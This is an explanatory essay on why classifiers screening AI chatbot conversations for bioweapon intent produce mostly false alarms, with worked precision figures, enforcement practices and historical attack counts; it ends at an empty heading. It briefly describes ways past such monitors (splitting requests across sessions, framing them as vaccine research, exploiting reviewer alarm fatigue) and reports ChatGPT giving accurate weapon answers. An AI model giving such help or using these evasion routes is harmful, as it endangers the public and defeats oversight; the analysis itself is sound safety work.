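# The base-rate problem in screening AI conversations for bioweapon intent

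## What a screening system for bioweapon intent looks for

Companies that run AI chatbots use classifiers to screen conversations for, among other things, requests for help with biological weapons, meaning viruses, bacteria or toxins that somebody intends to use to injure or kill. A classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to some category, such as dangerous biology. Nearly everyone who discusses viruses with a chatbot has an ordinary reason, such as homework or a laboratory job. A *weapons-seeker* is a user who wants help to make or use a biological weapon. The base-rate problem is that when weapons-seekers are rare enough, even a classifier that seldom errs will flag more innocent users than weapons-seekers, because it screens so many more innocent users.

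OpenAI told reporters in late 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google's Gemini app and Meta's assistant each have around a billion users, though TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that those two companies count monthly users, while OpenAI counts weekly ones. All member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by AI developers, have published commitments to safeguards against large-scale misuse, according to the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

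### The path of one message

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT why a respiratory virus keeps dying in her cell cultures. OpenAI trains the model to decline dangerous requests, so it may refuse before any classifier is involved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's flagship model, describes further safeguards. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers track patterns in the model's internal computations while it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check. The answer resumes only if the check finds nothing harmful.

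Every conversation also passes through a two-tier system. The first tier is a fast topical classifier, which sorts text only by subject. A question about cell cultures and viruses counts as biology, so it goes on to the second tier, a slower language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The reasoner compares the chatbot's response with a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. A system that runs a fast test on everything and a slower one on whatever the first picks out is called a *cascade*. OpenAI gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of the help this system restricts, so the user with the dying cultures may well get no answer, regardless of who she is.

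The classifier raises a flag when a score exceeds a chosen *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous text but also flags more harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. To catch more dangerous text while flagging less harmless text, the company needs a better classifier or more information. OpenAI explains in its July 2025 *ChatGPT agent* system card that it set the topical classifier's threshold to catch at least a fixed share of all biology-related text, and accepts that its safeguards "will sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses of the product".

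According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), blocking an answer also triggers automated review, with human review when the company thinks it necessary. Once an account crosses certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may monitor it more closely or move it to a configuration in which the model declines a wider range of questions. It may prompt the user to apply for *trusted access*, a scheme that gives sensitive biological capabilities only to vetted users. It may also remove the account's access to the most advanced biological capabilities while leaving the rest of the chatbot available. In more worrying cases, it suspends or bans the account.

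OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest description of human review. It covers violence in general, including mass shootings and bomb plots, and has no separate procedure for biology. Trained reviewers read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case as low-risk, refer it for closer investigation, or find an offence that warrants a ban. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A year earlier, OpenAI wrote that it might notify law enforcement in "egregious cases" involving biology. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also bans accounts and passes information to the authorities, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

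The consequences for a flagged user can range from one withheld answer to a visit from the police. How severe they should be depends a good deal on how often flags are correct.

### Five measures, and why accuracy is not among them

Imagine 1,000 users, five of whom are weapons-seekers. (The figure is absurdly high, and serves only to keep the numbers small.) A classifier examines all 1,000, with this result:

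| | Weapons-seekers | Innocent users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 986 | 987 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of screened users who are weapons-seekers (here 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%). *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of weapons-seekers that the classifier flags (4 out of 5, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent users that it flags (9 out of 995, or about 0.9%). *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct (4 out of 13, or 31%). The *flag rate* is the share of all screened users that it flags, correctly or not (13 in 1,000, or 1.3%). A company can calculate only the flag rate from its logs alone. For the other four, somebody has to find out which users are weapons-seekers.

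People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision because both involve innocent people being flagged, but the two divide by different totals. The false-positive rate is the share of the 995 innocent users who are flagged, which is small. Precision is the share of the 13 flags that are correct, and a reviewer needs it to judge a flagged account. On these numbers, more than two-thirds of flagged accounts belong to innocent people.

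Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. The classifier in the table made 990 correct decisions out of 1,000, so its developer can truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, even though its precision is 31%. A classifier that missed all five weapons-seekers and flagged five innocent users would also be 99% accurate, with a precision of zero. A program that flagged nobody would be 99.5% accurate. When almost everyone is innocent, nearly all of an accuracy score comes from not flagging innocent people, which a program can do without any ability to detect weapons-seekers.

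Suppose the classifier in the table, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, screens a group of 1,000 people in which half are weapons-seekers. It flags 400 of the 500 weapons-seekers and about 5 of the 500 innocent people. Its precision rises from 31% to about 99%, while its accuracy falls to about 90%. Precision depends on the share of weapons-seekers in the group, and in a test set the testers choose that share. A precision figure from a test set therefore does not carry over to live traffic unless the share is the same.

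Sometimes "99% accurate" means that the classifier catches 99% of the guilty and flags only 1% of the innocent. That is a better claim, but it still doesn't determine precision, the share of flags that are correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) works through an example with one attack for every hundred harmless events. The detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false. That share would be much higher among a billion AI users, where far fewer than one in a hundred is seeking weapons.

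Specialists make this mistake too. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading computer security conferences and judged that more than half used, at least in part, performance measures unsuited to the task. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that the base-rate fallacy, interpreting a detector's results without considering how rare its target is, occurs frequently in their field. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall together, and discussing false positives in relation to the number of harmless cases, so that readers can see how much work the false alarms will create. They also warn that even precision is misleading if the test data contain a higher proportion of attacks than the real world does, a warning that matters for any rare threat.

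### Messages, conversations and accounts

The figures in the table are counts of people, but most screening starts by flagging a few lines of text. The classifiers around ChatGPT agent scan user messages, the system's calls to outside tools, and the final output, at several points in each turn of a conversation. Screening at this level is fast enough for the system to block a response before the user reads it.

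But a few lines often reveal little. OpenAI notes in its account of how it screens for violence that a single message can look harmless when a longer pattern, within one conversation or across several, does not. Some users exploit this. Anthropic describes developers of conventional weapons who split their work across sessions so that no single session showed their goal. Looking at longer stretches is also useful for a reason specific to biology. For the *ChatGPT agent* card, OpenAI and outside experts mapped the steps to a biological weapon and concluded that an attacker would have to keep returning to the model for weeks or months. If they are right, failing to flag one message matters less than failing to flag the account.

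Accounts don't correspond exactly to people, though, because one person can open several accounts and many people can use the same one. Shared accounts are an acute problem when a business builds its own product on OpenAI's models, because requests from thousands of customers may then arrive under a single account. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk threshold first gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. To avoid punishing everyone for one user's behaviour, OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier to each end user's requests.

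A false-positive rate therefore means very little without knowing what is being counted, such as messages or users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless biology message in 1,000. If the errors are independent, a virologist who sends 200 such messages in a year has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag. But the errors are probably not independent. Her messages resemble one another, and a classifier that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify the next, so the false flags would be concentrated among fewer people, many of them biologists. A rule that acts on accounts only after repeated flags would give these users little protection against the classifier's mistakes.

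Prevalence also depends on the unit being counted. People seeking weapons presumably also ask chatbots about everyday matters such as dinner and train times, so their share of messages on dangerous biology will differ from their share of accounts or of all messages.

### Prohibited text and dangerous people

Precision is also ambiguous in another way. The *ChatGPT agent* card sorts biological content into ranked categories. The top category, weaponization, covers help that OpenAI thinks is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The next, high-risk dual use, covers any meaningful help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent. General scientific explanation counts as low-risk dual use.

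*Dual-use research* is work that can serve both medicine and weapons, such as studies of how viruses spread or evade immunity. A vaccine developer and an attacker may need the same technique and ask about it in the same words. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card argues that simply choosing between answering and refusing therefore works poorly, and the company now also trains its models to give a safe, high-level answer that omits practical detail.

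The taxonomy classifies text. A response counts as high-risk dual use because of what it would enable, so the system can block it without assessing the person who asked. A classifier correctly flags a request for a toxin recipe because the request is for prohibited text. But the person asking may be a student with a morbid curiosity or a novelist planning a plausible murder scene. The request may also come from OpenAI's bounty programme, in which selected researchers try to break through the company's biological safeguards, and a good tester's messages should look like an attacker's.

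A screening system needs two measures of precision. *Content precision* is the share of flagged conversations that contain prohibited text, and *intent precision* is the share in which the user is seeking a weapon. Suppose reviewers read 100 flagged conversations and find prohibited text in 90 of them, but only one of the 100 users wants a weapon. Content precision is 90% and intent precision is 1%. A company could truthfully report the first figure without revealing how few of the flagged users were seeking weapons. A careful weapons-seeker may also send only innocuous questions, which a classifier with perfect content precision would not flag.

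Which figure matters depends on the action. To withhold a recipe, a company only needs to be right about the text, because a recipe given to a novelist is just as dangerous if someone else finds it, and the novelist can manage without it. Reporting a user to the police requires a judgement about that person's intent. Bans fall between the two. A company can fairly close an account for breaking its rules whatever the user's motive, but a researcher who depends on the tool loses a lot. OpenAI describes account-level enforcement as "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

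## Why an accurate classifier still produces mostly false alarms

Prevalence, sensitivity and the false-positive rate are enough to calculate precision. The formula is Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change a probability, and it is easiest to derive here by counting.

Suppose a company screens N users. Write p for prevalence, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. There are N × p weapons-seekers, and the classifier flags a share s of them, which makes N × p × s correct flags. There are N × (1 − p) innocent users, and the classifier flags a share f of them, which makes N × (1 − p) × f false flags. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags. N appears in every term and cancels, leaving:

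precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Precision doesn't depend on how many people use the chatbot, because N cancels. If a classifier had the same error rates in a small town and across the whole world, the same share of its flags would be correct in both, as long as weapons-seekers were equally common. A billion users produce many false flags to review, but precision is low because weapons-seekers are rare.

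Dividing the correct flags by the false flags, instead of by all flags, gives the same result in the form of odds:

odds that a flag is correct = p / (1 − p) × s / f

The first fraction is the prior odds, the odds that a user picked at random is a weapons-seeker. The second is the likelihood ratio, how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a weapons-seeker than an innocent user. Their product is the posterior odds, the odds that a flagged user is a weapons-seeker. In the earlier table of 1,000 users, the prior odds were 5 to 995, or about 1 to 199, and the likelihood ratio was about 88. Multiplying them gives odds of 4 to 9, which matches the four correct flags and nine false ones.

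The odds form also implies that for half of a classifier's flags to be correct, its likelihood ratio must equal the number of innocent users per weapons-seeker. If that number is a million, the classifier must be a million times more likely to flag a weapons-seeker than an innocent user.

### A billion users and a thousand weapons-seekers

Suppose a chatbot has one billion weekly users, roughly as many as the largest services, and 1,000 of those users are weapons-seekers, a figure invented for illustration. Suppose also that the classifier has 99% sensitivity, which is generous. It flags 990 of the weapons-seekers and misses ten.

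With a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier also flags about 10 million innocent users, so only about one flag in 10,100 is correct. A developer might describe this classifier as "99% accurate". Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05%, or one innocent user in 2,000, reduces the false flags to about 500,000, so one flag in 506 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

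Rearranging the formula gives the false-positive rate needed for any other precision. For one flag in ten to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent user in 112,000. For nine in ten, the limit is about one in nine million. Rates this low are hard even to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, a developer would have to run the classifier on about three million independent harmless cases without an error.

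The number of weapons-seekers is the least certain figure in the example, so the table varies it tenfold in each direction, keeping sensitivity at 99%. Each cell gives the share of flags that are correct.

| False-positive rate | 100 weapons-seekers | 1,000 weapons-seekers | 10,000 weapons-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 101,000 | 1 in 10,100 | 1 in 1,010 |
| 0.05% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 506 | 1 in 52 |
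| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 | 10 in 11 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, precision changes about a hundredfold across the row, but the total number of flags hardly changes. The classifier raises about 500,100 flags a week if there are 100 weapons-seekers and about 509,900 if there are 10,000. A company would see a flag rate of 0.050% in the first case and 0.051% in the second. It could not tell from that difference how many weapons-seekers it had, because ordinary changes in what people ask about could easily move the rate by more.

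When sensitivity is already high, improving it further does little for precision. If the classifier caught all 1,000 weapons-seekers instead of 990, precision would rise from one in 506 to one in 501. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to about one in 254. The false-positive rate can also, at least in principle, keep falling after sensitivity has reached its limit of 100%.

### From messages to users

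These figures count each user once, but the chance of a false flag grows with each message a user sends. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages and its errors are independent. The chance that 200 harmless messages all pass is 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so an innocent user who sends that many has about a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag.

If all billion users each sent 200 messages, about 95 million innocent people would be flagged at least once. Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 weapons-seekers, they would make up only about one in 95,000 flagged users. To keep the share of innocent users flagged at 0.05%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one message in 400,000.

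One remedy is to ignore a single flag and wait for more, which works very well if the classifier's errors are independent. An innocent user who sends 200 messages then has about a 0.47% chance of collecting at least two flags and about a 0.015% chance of collecting at least three. With a three-flag threshold, roughly 150,000 out of a billion innocent users would be flagged.

It works badly if errors cluster in the same users, as they probably would for the virologist. In an extreme case, the total number of false flags stays the same, but they all fall on 1% of users. Each of these ten million people has a 5% chance of a false flag on every message and averages ten false flags in 200 messages, so nearly all of them will have at least one.

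Clustering therefore cuts the number of innocent people with at least one flag from 95 million to ten million. But it raises the number with three or more from about 150,000 to nearly ten million, so waiting for a third flag would rule out almost none of the innocent people who have been flagged.

Repeated screening also flags fewer innocent people if the errors cluster on the same users. Suppose a classifier screens a billion innocent users every week, with a false-positive rate of 0.05% per user per week. If its errors were independent, it would flag about 26 million of them at least once in a year. If it made the same mistakes every week, it would flag only the same 500,000. A company that kept a record of whom it had cleared would then have far fewer new cases to examine, though it might overlook someone whose intentions had changed.

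A company can only find out which of these patterns it has by studying its mistakes, because an average false-positive rate doesn't show who is wrongly flagged. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true positives.

### Recruits, intruders and spies

Psychologists made this argument well before anyone screened computer traffic. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) considered tests used by clinics and armies, including a questionnaire for finding recruits who would adjust badly to service. It picked out 55% of those recruits and 19% of the others. If 5% of 10,000 recruits were going to adjust badly, it would pick out 275 of them and 1,805 who would be fine, for a precision of about 13%.

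The questionnaire would classify roughly 80% of recruits correctly, whereas predicting that every recruit would adjust well would be correct for 95%. Meehl and Rosen held that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone. They complained that test developers "virtually never reported" base rates, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a test met that standard.

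*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the argument to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that correctly classifies 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

Axelsson's main example was a small network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, and treated ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. With perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, there is about one false alarm a day and precision is 66%. If sensitivity drops to 70%, precision only falls to about 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, there are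 100 false alarms a day and precision is around 2%. Axelsson concluded that intrusion-detection systems are limited more by how well they suppress false alarms than by how well they recognise attacks.

Axelsson then compared that requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. He called his probabilities subjective, and said that treating ten records as one event avoided the question of how much data a detector needs before it can fairly be said to have missed a break-in. His estimate of one break-in per 50,000 events still makes break-ins 20 times more common than the weapons-seekers in the billion-user example.

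The closest case to intent screening is the use of lie detectors to look for spies among government staff, which the US National Academies reviewed in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a fairly accurate test. If the threshold is set to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,606 employees fail, and 1,598 of them are innocent. If the threshold is raised to reduce false alarms, only 41 employees fail, 39 of them innocent, but eight spies pass.

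Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches six more spies but fails 1,559 more innocent people, about 260 for each extra spy. The strict threshold fails about 20 innocent people for each spy it catches. Catching the last few culprits usually produces many more false alarms per culprit than catching the first few, and an average precision figure doesn't show this. The committee judged the polygraph too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees.

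These numbers come from hypothetical populations, but the problem also occurs in practice. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, built a detector for attacks that misuse a computer's own legitimate tools. In tests, its accuracy averaged 99.4% and its precision 99.8%. It also caught all 83 malicious commands in a trial where Microsoft's Windows Defender caught eight, although some of the 83 came from its training data. When Stamp ran it on a live stream of commands from client machines, it produced far more false positives than expected, which Stamp attributed to the base rate. The paper doesn't report how many there were, so the size of the problem is unknown. Stamp advised against sending such a detector's results straight to analysts as alerts, at least without further filtering.

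Low base rates reduce the precision of detectors that understand language as well as those that match patterns in commands. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested large language models as judges of whether a chatbot's answer contained covert manipulation. In one category, needless refusal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 caught 99% of cases with 82% precision when half the answers were manipulative, which implies a false-positive rate of about 22%. By the formula above, precision would fall to about 19% if one answer in 20 were manipulative, and to about one in 220,000 if one in a million were.

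Using a newer model did not solve this. When the judges had no description of the kind of manipulation to look for, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10% of harmless answers, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1, but it missed 27% of manipulative answers, compared with 20% for GPT-4.1. Manipulation is a vaguer category than instructions for growing a virus, so a biology classifier may well have much lower error rates. It would still need an extremely low false-positive rate to have high precision at such a low prevalence.

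### When a flag is worth acting on

Screening a billion people for weapons-seekers can still be worthwhile, because even a low probability that a flag is correct can justify a minor follow-up. In Axelsson's medical example, a patient's 1% chance of being ill is reason enough for a second test but not for surgery.

In the billion-user example, a randomly chosen user has a one-in-a-million chance of being a weapons-seeker. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a flagged user has a one-in-506 chance, nearly 2,000 times higher. An unflagged user has a chance of about one in 100 million. The flagged group contains 99% of the weapons-seekers and only 0.05% of all users, so flagging is useful even though nearly everyone flagged is innocent.

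This classifier would fail badly by Meehl and Rosen's standard because it makes about 500,000 mistakes, while a program that flagged nobody would make only 1,000. But counting mistakes treats a false flag and a missed weapons-seeker as equally bad. The classifier wrongly flags about 505 people for every weapons-seeker it catches, so it does more good than harm if missing one weapons-seeker is more than about 505 times as bad as wrongly flagging one innocent user. Whether that is true depends on what happens to users after they are flagged.

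The same comparison can be put as a rule. Let q be the probability that a flag is correct, C the cost of acting on it, and H the harm that acting averts when the flag is correct. The company pays C every time and averts H in a share q of cases, so its average gain per flag is q × H − C. The gain is positive when:

q > C / H

A flag is worth acting on when its probability of being correct exceeds the burden of acting divided by the harm averted. The precision required therefore depends on the action, because reading a conversation, closing an account and calling the police impose very different burdens.

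Suppose a human review of a flagged user costs $50. If one in 506 flagged users is a weapons-seeker, the company spends about $25,300 on reviews for each weapons-seeker flagged. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would spend about $505,000. Reviewing users at random, without a classifier, would cost $50 million per weapons-seeker. Reviewing everyone the classifier had not flagged, in the hope of finding the ten it missed, would cost about $5 billion for each of the ten.

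By this measure $25,300 looks cheap, but the total is about $25 million a week, or $1.3 billion a year, assuming enough reviewers exist. Whether the money is well spent depends on H, which is the damage from an attack, multiplied by the chance that this person would otherwise have carried one out, multiplied by the chance that the company's action prevents it. H is much smaller than the damage itself, because most people who want a weapon would presumably fail to make one, and finding them doesn't guarantee stopping them.

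*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) makes a similar point about software that detects faked voices and faces during calls. A detector may correctly identify a fake only after the victim has sent the money, or the victim may ignore the warning. The paper proposes measuring the share of attacks that the whole system prevents, the share of legitimate calls that it leaves undisturbed, and precision at a stated base rate. Measuring only the share of attacks prevented isn't enough, because a system that interrupted every call could score well.

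The case for reviewing flags depends heavily on H. As an invented example, suppose one weapons-seeker in 10,000 would otherwise carry out an attack that does $1 billion of damage, and that intervening after a review stops half of these attacks. H is then $50,000, and a review programme costing $25,300 per weapons-seeker is worthwhile. If only one in 100,000 would have carried out the attack, H is $5,000 and the programme costs more than it saves. If the attack started a pandemic that did $1 trillion of damage, H would be $5 million even at one in 100,000, far more than the programme costs. People who agree about the classifier's performance may still disagree about whether to review its flags, because they have different views of how likely and how damaging an attack is.

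### Where the rule fails

It costs $25,300 to put one weapons-seeker in front of a reviewer, assuming the reviewer then recognises him. That is reasonable to expect if he has announced a plan to kill people, but a careful weapons-seeker's questions may look like those of a doctoral student, and the reviewer is reading the same text as the classifier. If that text doesn't distinguish the two, somebody would need to find out who the user is and what laboratory, if any, he works in.

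A reviewer who cannot tell the two apart prevents no harm, so H is close to zero and the review isn't worth even $50. Reviewers also wrongly suspect innocent people. If they did so with just one in 100 of the innocent users they examined, 5,000 would remain under suspicion each week, alongside at most 990 weapons-seekers.

Low precision can also make reviewers worse at their job. Axelsson found no experiments on people who watch for computer break-ins, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. The rule assumes that the 500th review of the day is as good as the first. If reviewers who have seen hundreds of innocent cases in a row start clicking through alerts without reading them properly, the company still pays $50 per review and the weapons-seeker gets past. An attacker could even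 encourage this. Axelsson mentions old security lore that a burglar should attack an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

C covers only the company's expense, but a ban or a police report also harms the user when the flag is wrong, so the rule must count that harm too. If we call it D, acting is worthwhile only if q × H exceeds C + (1 − q) × D. When C is negligible, this means the odds that the flag is correct must exceed D divided by H. If one flag in 506 is correct, those odds are 1 to 505, so the harm averted by acting against one weapons-seeker must be more than 505 times the harm done to one innocent user.

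Suppose a wrongful ban costs a researcher $1,000 in lost work. Banning everyone the classifier flagged would then cost innocent users about $505,000 for each weapons-seeker banned, and a weapons-seeker who opened another account would lose very little. Withholding a single answer does far less damage, so the same flag could easily justify it.

Even under the corrected rule, a large enough H can justify almost anything. If H were $1 billion, the rule would favour sending the police to 505 innocent people's homes to reach one weapons-seeker, as long as each mistaken visit did less than about $2 million of harm. Adding up harm in this way obscures the fact that the innocent people have done nothing wrong and get no say. Criminal law generally avoids this calculation. The police normally need grounds to suspect a particular person before they search that person's home or make an arrest, and a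 one-in-506 chance would rarely be enough, however terrible the crime.

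## How rare weapons-seekers are: attack records and company disclosures

The one-in-506 figure depends on an invented number, the 1,000 weapons-seekers among a billion users. People who want a biological weapon are unlikely to say so in a survey, so the evidence on how many there are is indirect, mostly records of past attacks and what has become public about AI companies' users.

### Attacks, plots and hoaxes

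In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) tried to list every publicly known twentieth-century case in which somebody illicitly used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent. A later revision covers more than 270 alleged cases through the end of 2000. Carus counted a case as bioterrorism if the perpetrators had political, religious, ecological or other ideological aims. He confirmed 27 of the 54 alleged bioterrorism cases and 56 of the 82 criminal cases. In another 113 cases, he couldn't tell whether the perpetrators were criminals or terrorists. He confirmed 97 of these, but nearly all were anthrax hoaxes, for which he confirmed only that somebody had made a threat.

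*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) analysed a University of Maryland database that runs from 1990 to 2020. The database covers intentional acts, plans and threats of violence by people acting independently of any state, and excludes crimes with no ideological motive. Of the 565 events, 123 involved biological agents, which killed 19 people and injured 59. Chemical agents were involved in 434 events and killed 965 people.

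Two other papers cite smaller counts. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents over half a century. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes its figures from a 2015 review of the risks of virus research, which listed crimes and terrorism separately.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carus | Alleged terrorist cases, including threats | 1900–2000 | 54 | 0.5 |
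| Carus | Alleged criminal cases, including threats | 1900–2000 | 82 | 0.8 |
| Tin and colleagues | Ideological attacks, plans and threats | 1990–2020 | 123 | 4.0 |
| *From pandemics to preparedness* | Terrorist attacks | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Crimes | 1990–2015 | 24 | 1.0 |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Terrorist incidents | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1.0 |

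Different definitions probably explain much of the spread, since a count that includes plans and threats will be higher than a count of attacks alone. But even the highest figure is only about four events a year worldwide.

A chatbot with a billion users reaches roughly an eighth of the world's population. If the people behind these events were as likely as everyone else to use it, it would have about one such user every two years. Assuming that each weapons-seeker stays interested for about a year, the figure of 1,000 would be right only if there were around 2,000 weapons-seekers for every recorded event.

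That ratio is high but not absurd, because most people would abandon the process before it led to an attack or even a publicly known plot. According to *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism*, a teaching text on non-proliferation, few terrorists have contemplated using biological agents, fewer have made a serious effort to develop them, and fewer still have tried to use them. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argue that the main barrier is skill rather than obtaining the material, because living organisms behave unpredictably and turning one into a weapon takes a long period of trial and error. Somebody who asked a chatbot a few questions and then gave up would count as a weapons-seeker for screening purposes but would never appear in a list of attacks.

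The lists also miss some people who carried out attacks. Carus observes that virtually all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, often because the plan depends on nobody realising the outbreak was deliberate. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in Oregon with salmonella. The attack made 751 people ill, according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a paper on emergency medicine. The first official account did not appear until 1997.

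All these counts end by 2020, before ChatGPT existed. If chatbots make a weapon seem more achievable, people who would not have tried to get one before may now try. In 2024, Lentzos and colleagues doubted that the AI of the time would lead to more use of biological weapons within a few years, partly because much of the information chatbots could provide was already on the internet. Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

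The record also suggests that many weapons-seekers want something much cruder than a pandemic virus. Ricin, a plant toxin, accounts for 51 of the 123 biological events in Tin and colleagues' paper, and sewage accounts for four. Carus found that terrorists and criminals had acquired and used agents of little or no value in war. A company that screens mainly for pathogens capable of killing millions is therefore looking for people who barely appear in the historical record. They could be far rarer than people who want a biological weapon of any kind.

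### Hundreds of ChatGPT users

AI companies can observe people long before an attack. On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies.

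News accounts differ on when users made these requests. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, places them in the summer of 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* dates them from that summer onward. This fits better with Mediafax's *WSJ: ChatGPT a oferit instrucțiuni despre crearea armelor biologice*, a Romanian summary that dates some of the exchanges to early 2026. The difference matters because several hundred people in three months would imply a much higher rate than several hundred in a year.

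The figure covers only users whom somebody noticed making such requests. Pearl points out that the newspaper didn't fully explain how OpenAI detected them. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. Some poisons, such as ricin, come from living things and count as biological weapons, but others are ordinary chemicals, and the coverage doesn't separate the two. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of ChatGPT's answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not alert the authorities, and US law did not require it to.

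The users' intent is unclear from these accounts. Pearl thinks the Journal's story strongly implies that these were real uses of ChatGPT and not safety exercises. Mediafax relays a more direct indication of intent from at least one user, who asked about ricin and also said something about killing his parents. Other companies' chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, received similar requests. People familiar with those exchanges told the Journal that they couldn't tell whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing what the chatbots would say.

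If "hundreds" means 500, these users are about one in 2.4 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. This is within a factor of three of the one-in-a-million prevalence in the billion-user example, but the agreement means little because the count could be far too high or far too low.

The estimate of how many people seek weapons could be too high, because many people ask about them for other reasons. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes conversations that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, shared with the Times, in which ChatGPT answered questions about carrying out a biological attack. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Times that an AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release, according to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological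 weapons, NYT reports*. Reporters also test chatbots, and Inc. mentions an investigation in which the British broadcaster LBC got instructions for several weapons from Grok. Lentzos and colleagues describe an exercise at MIT in which undergraduates asked chatbots how somebody might obtain a dangerous virus.

Curious people may well outnumber all of these groups. News coverage of the danger probably adds to their number, since some readers will want to see whether the chatbot answers. CybersecAsia attributes a surge in requests to OpenAI's upgrade of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The count could have risen because the more capable model attracted more weapons-seekers, because more people were testing it, or because OpenAI was watching more closely.

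The count could be too low because it includes only people whom OpenAI noticed, and it would most easily notice those who stated their purpose. Anthropic argues that someone who is openly malicious is often not very sophisticated, because he is "committing [his] dangerous acts in plain sight". A more capable person can ask for the same help by describing the work as vaccine research. Some people may not know that they are working on a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic science or defence.

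This tendency has exceptions. Carus recalls that US intelligence officials overlooked the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo even though it was openly hostile to the United States. The cult had a trained chemist, and in 1995 it injured about 5,500 people in Tokyo with the nerve agent sarin. But if Anthropic is broadly right, a count of people who openly ask for weapons will disproportionately include those least able to make them.

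### Five cases at Anthropic

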